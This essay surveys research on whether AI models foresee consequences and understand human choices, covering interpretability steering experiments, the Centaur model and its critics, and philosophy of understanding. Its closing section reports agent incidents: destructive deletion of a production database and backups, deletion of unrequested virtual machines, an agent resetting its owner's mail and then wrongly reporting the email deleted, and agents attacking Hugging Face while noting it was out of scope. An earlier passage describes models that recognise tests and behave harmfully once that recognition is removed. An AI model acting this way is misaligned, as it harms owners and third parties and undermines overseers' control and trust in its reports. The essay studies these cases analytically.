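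Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When one of the more capable models is about to write "accountant", patterns that stand for that word cause it to write "an" before it instead of "a". In couplets, pushing the models with 8 billion parameters or more towards a new rhyme also changed the last word. But the words in between hardly adapted. When the researchers gave the altered line without its last word to a model they weren't steering, it often returned to the original rhyme, in nearly 60 per cent of cases. (They note that this figure is too high, because they used only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly in the first place.)

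The two studies differ on how much a planned ending shapes the words before it, but both find that a model can represent a word in its internal state before writing it, and that changing this state changes what it writes. But the word is the model's own upcoming action rather than one of its consequences. An AI agent may represent the command "delete" well before writing it without representing anything about what the command will do to the firm.

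A network trained on the board game Othello comes closer to representing something outside the text. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that the network, trained on lists of moves without being shown a board, had formed a representation of which squares held which pieces. When they edited that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board. This showed that the network used the representation the probe had read. Sion points out, however, that the network represented the current board, not the one that would follow a move the player decides against.

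### A choice that researchers could reverse

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like set of word patterns in Claude, the J-space, and used it as another way to intervene. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

When given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a second line ending in "coming fight". The pattern for "fight" was already active at the start of that second line. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The planned rhyme also affected an earlier word, as in Maar and colleagues' experiment.

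In another of their experiments, the model was given a record of choices between A and B, ending with A, and was told that the latest result made it happy or sad. It then had to consider whether to repeat or switch, and answer with one letter. After "happy", words like "repeat" were prominent in the J-space and the model answered A. After "sad", words like "switch" were prominent and it answered B. When the researchers swapped these patterns, both answers flipped.

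This is good evidence that the model's unspoken decision to repeat or switch controlled the letter it gave. It is weaker evidence of foresight, because the prompt stated a result that had already happened, and the patterns the researchers swapped represented the strategy rather than a predicted outcome. A more direct test of foresight would replace only the expected result of choosing A and check whether the strategy changed.

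Other experiments show that such a replacement can work for intermediate facts. The model normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered 6. On a set of 50 such questions, this kind of replacement produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model might also treat "the accounts are gone" as an intermediate fact, but no one in these studies tested this.

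### What broadcasting would mean for awareness

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space makes information available for many tasks, as a global workspace would. They replaced "France" with another country in the J-space while the model answered different questions. When they substituted "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The replacement succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for concepts that were strongly present in the J-space before the replacement.

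When the model represents a concept, typically only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in that representation lies in the J-space. Yet when the researchers asked the model to think of an item and name it, replacing just this part with the matching part for another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the rest.

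They also found something like ignition, the sudden spread of activity that Dehaene and Naccache describe in the brain. The researchers fed the model mixtures of two country names. Its state varied smoothly with the mixture in early layers, but settled on one country or the other from a little over a third of the way through the network. They warn that they don't know how closely this resembles ignition in a brain, and they did not find the separate specialised processors that the theory describes.

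Suppose the expected loss of the accounts appeared in the AI agent's J-space, and replacing it changed the delete command. Dehaene and Naccache identify being conscious of something with its entry into a workspace. On their view, this result would be strong evidence that the agent was conscious of the loss, provided that the J-space really is a workspace. The result would also meet part of what Levy's thesis requires, although he would want to know whether the agent had checked the loss against a wide range of its goals. It would not answer Block's question about feeling. *J-Space*, an outside explainer that repeats a small example on an open model, states that the work neither demonstrates nor rules out subjective experience.

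Failing to find the loss in the J-space would show less than finding it there. The method finds only concepts that match a single token, and "the firm will have no accounts" does not. The model can also use information that stays outside the J-space. When it continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks the lines at about the right place without any number appearing in the J-space. The character count appears only when someone asks for it or for something that depends on it. An AI agent might similarly spare a folder because of information that is not available to it for reasoning. A defender of the consciousness condition would deny that the agent had chosen, in the full sense, to spare the folder, even though it acted on the right information.

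### Outcomes, wording and delay

Behaviour can also show whether a model responds to an outcome or only to the words around it. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2022) tested this with imaginary premises. After a premise that mentions vegetables, a model may prefer to continue with "carrots" instead of "fish", either because it followed the premise or because it favours "carrots" near "vegetables". To distinguish the two, the researchers kept the premise but made the next sentence about reality, where "fish" was correct. A model that understood the difference should no longer have preferred "carrots". Of the models tested, only GPT-3 showed a substantial drop in such preferences, and only on the larger, artificially generated set of sentences.

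Those models are now very old, but the method would suit the AI agent. We could ask it either to "delete" a folder or to "tidy it away", where both commands erase the files, and tell it that there is or isn't a backup. If the agent attends to the outcome, it will hesitate only when there is no backup, whichever wording we use. If it attends to the wording, it will hesitate over "delete" even when the backup makes deletion harmless.

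Recent work has focused on whether models take account of outcomes several steps ahead. Reasoning models write out long deliberations before they answer, often about what each option would lead to. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) turned these deliberations into search trees, which are diagrams of the options and what follows from them, to find out whether they amount to real planning. They found that the planning was short-sighted.

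*Why Reasoning Fails To Plan* (2026) reaches a similar view of AI agents in artificial environments with fully specified rules. It argues that reasoning one step at a time makes an agent greedy, so it takes whatever looks best now. Suppose one action earns 3 points and ends the game, while another earns nothing but leads to 10 points two moves later. A greedy agent takes the 3 points. If asked where the other action led, it might well answer correctly, just as the patient EVR could describe consequences that did not guide his decisions. An agent's written list of consequences is therefore poor evidence that the later ones affected its choice.

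### What models can report about themselves

If a model could reliably report what guides it, researchers could ask whether it had considered the loss of the accounts. Gurnee and colleagues tested a limited form of self-report. They told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its internal states and asked what it detected. While the model was reading the question, they added a single J-space pattern, such as the one for "lightning". In most trials the model named the planted concept. It did not say "lightning" earlier in its answer, so the pattern affected its words mainly when it reached the report.

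In this situation the model's report depended on its actual state. People in the choice-blindness experiments sometimes did worse, giving as reasons features that their chosen face didn't have. But a planted word is much simpler than a tendency, such as a habit of deleting files without checking for a backup. To report a tendency, a model has to describe correctly what it would do in many situations, including ones it isn't in.

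A training experiment suggests that what a model would say about itself is connected to what it does. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This shows that training a model's reports can change its conduct, but not that a model will notice and admit a tendency it already has.

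Researchers can sometimes find such tendencies without asking the model. In a model that the team had trained to write malicious code, the J-space contained the words "secretly" and "trick". The researchers used an instrument to read these words from the model's internal states, so the words don't show what the model would tell a user.

Models' reports of experience are even harder to interpret. When the team suppressed the strongest J-space patterns in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the models described their own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. Their language changed in the same way when they described a person opening a letter from someone who had been silent for years. The J-space seems to support vivid descriptions of experience in general, so the change gives no particular reason to think that the models had been reporting their own feelings.

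Some models also appear to detect when researchers are testing them. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-space, and removing them could lead the model to behave harmfully where it had not before. This complicates the test with a dummy folder and a real one, since an AI agent might spare the real accounts because it has recognised either the loss or the test. To find out which, researchers would need to suppress the signs of test recognition and see whether the agent still spares the real folder.

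## Whether AI models understand human decisions or only predict them

Researchers also use language models to predict people's choices, and they can check these predictions against what people did. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. They then took Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further to predict only the participants' responses. They left the original network unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of its size.

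### How well Centaur predicts

A transcript might record that slot machine F gave 47 points and machine J gave 62, then stop just before the participant's next press. Centaur assigns each key a probability. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the key the person pressed, averaged over all presses, so lower is better. A model that always assigns two keys equal probabilities scores 0.69.

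The team trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialist models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. It beat the specialists in all but one experiment. The table converts these scores, along with the scores on two new tasks, into the probability each model typically gave to the choice a person made. (This is a geometric mean, which is not the same as the share of choices a model got right.)

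| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine game with a third machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although the team had deliberately left logic experiments out of the training data. So it had learned more than the habits of the people it was trained on. But some of the new tasks were close to ones in the training data, which included the spaceship story and slot-machine games with two machines or more than three.

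In all these tests, Centaur read a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Playing a whole game alone is harder. Binz and colleagues tested this with the horizon task, a game with two slot machines in which the player has either one free choice or six. A player with six choices left has a reason to try the machine she knows less about, because she can use what she learns, but a player with only one left does not. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did.

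*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less human-like play in the same game. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialist model did, but when it played alone, it did not respond to the number of remaining choices as people do. Both sets of figures may be right, because the first team compared total points and an overall measure of exploration, while the second tracked the share of best choices over the course of the game. If so, Centaur can match human scores even though, unlike people, it does not value information for its later use.

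### Taking away the instructions

If the rules of a game changed, people would play differently, and a model that understood their choices should predict the difference. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed the task from the text they gave Centaur and left only the sequence of choices. Centaur could still beat the specialist models. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use such patterns without knowing what the choices are about.

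Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it does best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. In separate tests, Liu and Ding removed the instructions, removed everything except the key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two of the four with only the key presses. When told to press J every time, it should have predicted J throughout, but it kept predicting the original participants' choices, again better than the specialist models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

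The false order is a weaker test than it looks, because the transcripts came from people who had never received that order and had sometimes pressed I. Any reader would notice that these participants were ignoring the order and would stop expecting them to press J. A fairer test would compare Centaur with people who had received the order. Removing the instructions is also an ambiguous test, because the rest of the transcript reveals much of the task. For example, one line in the garden task states how many points the participant would have earned by planting the tree.

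Centaur predicted people less well after each of these changes, so it was making some use of the context. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks shift the burden of proof but do not refute the research programme. The Centaur team did not reply to Live Science's questions before publication. In a later paper from the team, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), Centaur predicted people better than its base model on tasks outside its training data, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but it doesn't show that Centaur follows instructions.

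Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested many more tasks. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data, then gave eight of them transcripts from 27 experiments, removing more of the text each time. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two keys scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 on the full transcript and 0.48 without the instructions, it keeps (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or 84 per cent, of its advantage.

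On average, the models kept 84 per cent without the instructions. But when Oh and Gobet also made the details vague, so that a specific number of points became "some points", the models did worse than guessing. They did even worse when given only the choices and a minimal statement of the options. The predictions therefore depended on what participants had seen and been told. The strangeness of the altered text may explain part of the drop, since a model that only lacked information should do no worse than guessing.

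Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. The models thus used the order only where it carried information. Oh and Gobet tested smaller models related to Centaur, but the results make it doubtful that such models rely only on patterns in the key presses.

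In other tests, Centaur performed beyond human limits. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from *Science*, describes tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, and the testers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Centaur failed to predict how lengthening a list of digits, a simple change to a memory test, affects people.

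### Expecting people to be sensible

Predicting people's choices also means predicting their mistakes. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 on average, yet 80 per cent of them preferred the certain sum.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025, first released in June 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 with a large dataset of human decisions. Whether the models simulated people or predicted them, their answers followed expected value more closely than people's choices did.

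People make a similar mistake about one another. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' predictions match how people expect others to act rather than how they actually act. This is to be expected of a system that learned from people's explanations of each other, because people usually give sensible reasons in those explanations.

Those models are now old, and many newer studies examine what models themselves choose, which may differ from what they expect people to choose. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on risky choices. The reasoning models were close to rational and largely unaffected by the order or framing of the options, while the conversational models were less rational and slightly more human-like. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models chose more rationally when they could reason before answering. Bini, Cong and colleagues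 (2026) report that more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences but often rational answers about beliefs.

Binz and colleagues provide more direct evidence about prediction, from experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models, trained only to predict text, got better at predicting people with each generation. The further training that turns them into assistants made them worse at it, and the loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that this training rewards correct answers and so overwrites the human errors a base model has learned. The losses are small, and they were measured in open models rather than the leading commercial ones. Centaur's gains also show that further training does not always make a model worse at predicting people.

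### What other people believe

Predicting a decision often requires knowing what the person wrongly believes. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues gave models stories such as one in which Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket till, unable to see that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o correctly identified whether the character knew about the problem more than 95 per cent of the time. But it correctly predicted her next action in only about half the stories, and correctly judged whether that action was reasonable in about 15 per cent. It seems to have identified that Mary was unaware of the mould without using this to predict that she would pay.

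An early reasoning model, o1-preview, did better, scoring about 84 per cent on actions and 60 per cent on judgments. When the researchers reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about what the character knew and guided its reasoning, it scored more than 90 per cent on both. So GPT-4o could make the inference but often failed to do so without this help.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), by Elif Akata and colleagues, found a similar gap in a game where two players do best by taking turns getting their preferred option. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate but did not adapt its own choices, much as the patient EVR could describe what would happen without being guided by it. GPT-4 coordinated better when the researchers had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

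### Predicting one particular person

Most of these tests concern people in general, but a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested predictions about individuals. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

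Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues got less encouraging results in a 2025 study of "digital twins", models of individuals built from their answers to long questionnaires. They compared each twin's responses with the person's in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The new studies often required judgments very different from anything in the questionnaires, while Park's interviews covered people's lives and opinions, which are also the subject of many survey questions.

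Brief personal facts help even less. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. These details changed the models' predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Such facts may describe a group reasonably well but leave out why one member made a particular decision.

Understanding a person should also help a model predict her choices in a different kind of task. But Oh and Gobet point out that neither of the two large collections of experiments tracks the same person across experiments. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) begins to address this with a dataset of 273,343 decisions, using people's choices in one task to predict their choices in another.

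### What understanding would add

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a clerk will delete the firm's largest folder on Friday. If it understands his decision, it should also correctly predict what he would do if the situation changed, for example if he learned that there was no backup, or if the folder held his own photographs. Accurate prediction alone does not show understanding. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) illustrates this with a small model trained only on the kind of sums that give a gamble's average pay-off. The researchers could still use its internal states to account for human choices between gambles. Another model, Centaur, partly passes the test of changed situations. It handled a new story and an extra slot machine, but not a longer list of digits.

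The model should also be able to give reasons that the clerk would recognise as his. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. The researchers told models that people had chosen 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas", two invented currencies. Someone who made that choice could explain it by saying that 28 is more than 26, but ChatGPT-4o inferred in every query that people preferred Tenits as a currency. The models also tended to favour Tenits in their own choices. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can misjudge their own reasons, so the clerk's agreement is good evidence for an explanation but not proof.

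Third, the explanation should cover many cases. "He clears the largest folder every Friday" covers many Fridays, but "he believes old files have backups and wants to avoid complaints about space" also covers what he will do with email and paper. Several critics think Centaur offers nothing of this kind. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that predicting behaviour successfully does not imply explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment by Mark Orr and colleagues, calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

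Centaur can still help people find explanations. Binz and colleagues used data from an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the data and suggested that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fitted people's choices better than the rules in the original study, but worse than Centaur did. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and in all of them people had picked the product with fewer good ratings but a good rating from a more reliable expert.

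The researchers therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations. Suppose only the best of four experts likes the first product, and only the two least reliable like the second. Counting the experts who like each product gives scores of 1 and 2. Giving each expert half the weight of the next most reliable one gives scores of 1 and 0.375. If counting has a weight of 0.3 and reliability 0.7, the first product wins by 1 to 0.86. The new rule fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and anyone can read it and apply it to a new pair of products.

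In this case Centaur's predictions showed where an explanation was wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 and the researchers supplied the explanation. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices could also hold for people. But the task closely resembled one in Centaur's training data, and its trials were independent and gave no feedback. The researchers recommend using human participants for tasks less like those in that data.

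### Thinking a decision through again

Some philosophers think that understanding a decision requires going through it again in one's own mind, not just having a good explanation of it. R. G. Collingwood defended this view for history in *The Idea of History* (1946). He wrote that a historian who reads a Roman emperor's edict must picture the problem as the emperor saw it, consider the alternatives, and see the reasons for choosing one of them. He thought that we can re-enact only thoughts this way, not sensations or feelings, so his view does not obviously rule out that a machine that reasons but feels nothing could understand a decision.

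Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon after, proposed that in everyday life we predict what other people will do by running pretended beliefs and desires through our own decision-making, without acting on the result. Opponents of this simulation theory think we rely on an informal theory of how minds work.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols objected that if people predict others by simulating them, their predictions should reproduce others' errors. In a study by Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own one-dollar lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been given one wanted $1.96. Most people find this surprising, though simulating the ticket holders should have led them to expect it. Defenders of simulation can reply that imagining a ticket differs from holding one, so the simulation started from the wrong inputs. The finding that people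 expect others to be more rational than they really are raises the same problem for simulation.

A language model could re-enact a decision in a similar way. It could take the clerk's beliefs as premises, for example that there is a backup and that he must free space by five o'clock, and work out what to do. But the simulation could be wrong if the model makes decisions differently from the person. A reasoning model that ignores how options are framed would mispredict people who are influenced by framing, unless it also used knowledge of their typical errors.

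*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur is never in the participant's position, because its task in every experiment is to finish a story about someone else. But a novelist also does this, and may work through the character's options to finish the story. Centaur's predictions don't show whether it does anything similar. Its developers plan to look for the internal patterns that go with particular decision processes, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. They would also have to change those patterns, because finding a pattern doesn't show that the model uses it.

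### The Chinese Room

In 1980, John Searle argued that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program. He imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand Chinese either, since it does nothing that he doesn't do. In the same way, he could pass out perceptive answers about why a clerk deleted a folder without knowing that they were about a clerk.

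According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, may understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics responded that the memorised program might support a second understanding of Chinese that he cannot access, just as he cannot access most of what his brain does.

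The systems reply shows that Searle's own ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the room understands it, since no single brain cell understands Chinese either, but it doesn't prove that the room does. Searle thought that brains have causal powers that a program lacks, but he could not say which of them produce understanding. His argument also grants that the room gives every right answer, so no test of its answers could show whether it understands. Someone who accepts his view can agree that a model correctly explains the clerk's choice in every situation and still deny that it understands the explanation.

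### Outcomes that have to be lived through

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul describes a difficulty that people share with machines. In her example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it tell you it is wonderful, but you can't know what it would be like for you, and it would change what you want. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. In Savage's framework, a would-be parent could not assign a utility to parenthood, because she learns what it is worth to her only by becoming a parent.

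One reply is that someone deciding whether to have a child could ask parents who resemble her. If most of them are glad they had children, she has evidence that she would be glad too. Paul doubts that this is enough, because someone who decides only on other people's reports gives up deciding from her own point of view. Paul suggests that a person can instead choose a new life to discover what it is like.

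Paul's argument doesn't show that only parents can understand the decision to have a child. A woman deciding whether to have her first child doesn't know what parenthood will be like, so that knowledge can't be among her reasons. A childless friend can know all her reasons, and perhaps a machine can too. More ordinary decisions are harder for a machine without feelings to understand. Someone who books a dentist's appointment for a toothache wants the pain to stop because of how it feels, which such a machine doesn't know.

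### Judging pain without having felt it

A few people are born unable to feel pain, so researchers can study how far someone can understand a feeling without having had it. Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer tested twelve of them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients rated the pain in verbal descriptions of painful situations about as highly as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in photographs and films of faces.

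Patients who could not feel pain did worse with video clips of people getting hurt in which nobody's reaction could be seen or heard. Their ratings were lower and varied more, and they found the clips less unpleasant. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher ratings, a link the researchers did not find in people who could feel pain. Perhaps the more empathetic patients had learned to make up for the missing experience.

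This supports Semler's claim that someone can learn about pain from the outside, at least pain that others have described or shown. It also suggests that such knowledge might fail when there is no reaction to go by. A language model learns from an enormous number of descriptions, so it may do well when a situation resembles one of them. But an AI agent about to delete a folder is more like someone watching the silent clips, because nobody has yet reacted to the loss. It might know that people dislike losing their work and still underestimate how much this loss would matter.

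The comparison has limits. The patients could feel fear, sadness and other kinds of discomfort, so the study does not show what a being with no feelings could understand. And although the patients underestimated pain, they may still have understood why others avoid it.

### Whether one has to be a chooser

People can understand decisions they have never made themselves. A childless friend can understand a choice to have children, and historians can understand the choices of Roman emperors. We can also explain a choice without re-enacting the reasoning behind it. Damasio could explain EVR's ruinous decisions by frontal lobe damage, without having to find them sensible. This kind of explanation may be the best available for a habit or a symptom.

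However, most decisions make some sense to the person making them, and understanding that sense requires the ability to compare options in light of that person's beliefs and aims. Deliberation consists mostly of such comparison. A system without this ability might, like Dennett's Martian, predict the clerk perfectly and not understand why he deleted the folder. To this extent, understanding choices requires an ability that choosers have, but it does not require the system to act on the result, have anything at stake, or meet List's conditions for free will.

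Feeling is harder to rule out as a requirement for understanding. A model doesn't seem to need feelings to follow the clerk's reasoning about disk space, but it may need them to fully grasp why someone in pain will accept almost any risk to end it. The study of people who cannot feel pain suggests that a model without feelings would make mistakes mainly where no one had described or shown the suffering. Researchers could test this by asking models and people to judge how a choice would affect someone, first with that person's reaction in the text and then without it.

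## What AI agents in use show about their grasp of consequences

AI agents that manage files, mail and servers leave records of the commands they ran, and often of what they wrote before running them. Some of these records describe losses much like that of the firm's accounts. An agent may cause such a loss without expecting it, expect it and go ahead anyway, or expect some harm but be wrong about how much or who will suffer it. Criminal law makes similar distinctions between negligence, recklessness and knowledge. The record of an incident doesn't always show what the agent expected.

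### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, gave a first-hand account in April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database his customers depended on, along with its backups, in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, which hosted the data.

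The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers test changes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes Crane as writing that the agent met an obstacle and decided by itself to "fix" the problem by deleting a volume. The volume, a unit of storage, held the live data.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what he calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the confession showed that the agent had skipped basic checks, assumed the wrong environment and acted on guesses. If so, it presumably expected to lose only test data. Like Aristotle's man who thinks his spear has a button on its tip, it was wrong about a present fact and therefore about the result.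 It could state the rules afterwards, so they were probably already in the text it was reading, but it ran the command anyway.

The confession is weak evidence, however, because the agent wrote it after the deletion and in answer to a question. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat the details with caution, since some come from the chatbot itself. It adds that the company hadn't realised the agent could get this kind of access, so the people involved had not foreseen the loss either. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, after a disruption that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* puts at more than 30 hours.

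The cause is harder to identify in an incident that OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released in July 2026. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security firm, the model had permission to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers) that the user had named. When it couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and shut down programs running on them. Running programs are a sign that someone is using a machine, and the model may have missed that sign or noticed it and carried on.

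Agents can sometimes recognise a harm they did not foresee. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo its own work. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents corrected themselves, so they evidently could tell that the result was bad once they saw it.

### An agent that reset its own mail

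The best-described case of a misjudged consequence is in *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026). They set up six AI agents, each on its own virtual machine, with email, a lasting memory and the ability to run almost any command. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

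One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep secret a made-up password that she had emailed to it. Ash agreed but then revealed in a public channel that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. It suggested some partial remedies, but she kept pressing, and it found that it could reset the whole email account on its machine. Ash called this the "nuclear" option and asked her twice to confirm. She approved it both times, and Ash reset the account.

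The reset removed the mail software that had taken Chris and his colleagues a long time to install, and he had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that it had deleted the email containing the secret, but Chris could still see the email on the mail provider's website. The next day Ash wrote in a public post that "Nuclear options work".

Ash had less drastic options. Shapira and colleagues point out that it could have asked Natalie to change her password, which would have made the old one useless to anyone who found it. It could also have told her it couldn't delete the email, or asked Chris before destroying something of his.

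Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash failed to realise that the reset would also stop its owner from using the mail. The record fits this but also shows some foresight. Ash called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, which suggests it had classed the action as drastic. But the person it asked wanted the email gone and would lose nothing, and Ash was also wrong about the benefit of the reset. Shapira and colleagues also give a more general explanation, that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom they serve, who else their actions affect, and what they owe to each.

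One could test this by repeating the episode with different reminders. If Ash still resets the account when reminded that Chris will lose his mail set-up, but stops when told that the email will survive on the provider's server, it is responding to whether the plan works, not to whether it harms Chris. If each reminder stops it on its own, the problem was probably that neither fact had come up.

### The frame problem

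Shapira and colleagues compare Ash's mistake to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Early AI programs reasoned from explicit rules. For example, a rule that painting a block makes it red doesn't imply that the block stays where it was, so the programmer has to add that too. With 20 actions and 50 facts, there are 1,000 action-fact pairs, and in most of them the action doesn't change the fact. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay the same unless something changes them.

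Philosophers took up the broader problem of how an agent can find the few consequences that matter without going through all of them. In 1984, Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but it has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a robot that tries to work out every implication of its actions. That robot is still proving facts about the colour of the walls and the turning of the wagon's wheels when the bomb explodes.

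The comparison fits the broader version better than the original one. Ash had no trouble with what the reset would leave unchanged, except that it wrongly expected the stored email to disappear. Its main mistake was to overlook a side effect, as Dennett's first robot did. A language model has also read a lot about email and accounts, so Ash might well have answered correctly if asked whether Chris could still use his mail after a reset. If so, it had the knowledge but didn't use it when it was needed. Shalom Schwartz found that people, too, differ in how readily they think of consequences for others without being asked.

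### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

In July 2026, about 700 of the agents OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and actions for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

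The agents often wrote that what they were doing was not part of their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another called the attack outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

These agents expected that the people running the test would object, and most of them carried on. But an agent can know that an action is forbidden without foreseeing what it will do to someone. Most of the passages METR quotes on this point are about permission and don't mention what might happen to Hugging Face or to the people whose data it stores. One agent did write that it had found signs of a "massive real HF security breach", so it was not treating the matter as an exercise. It wondered whether to notify anyone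 and concluded there was no user to tell.

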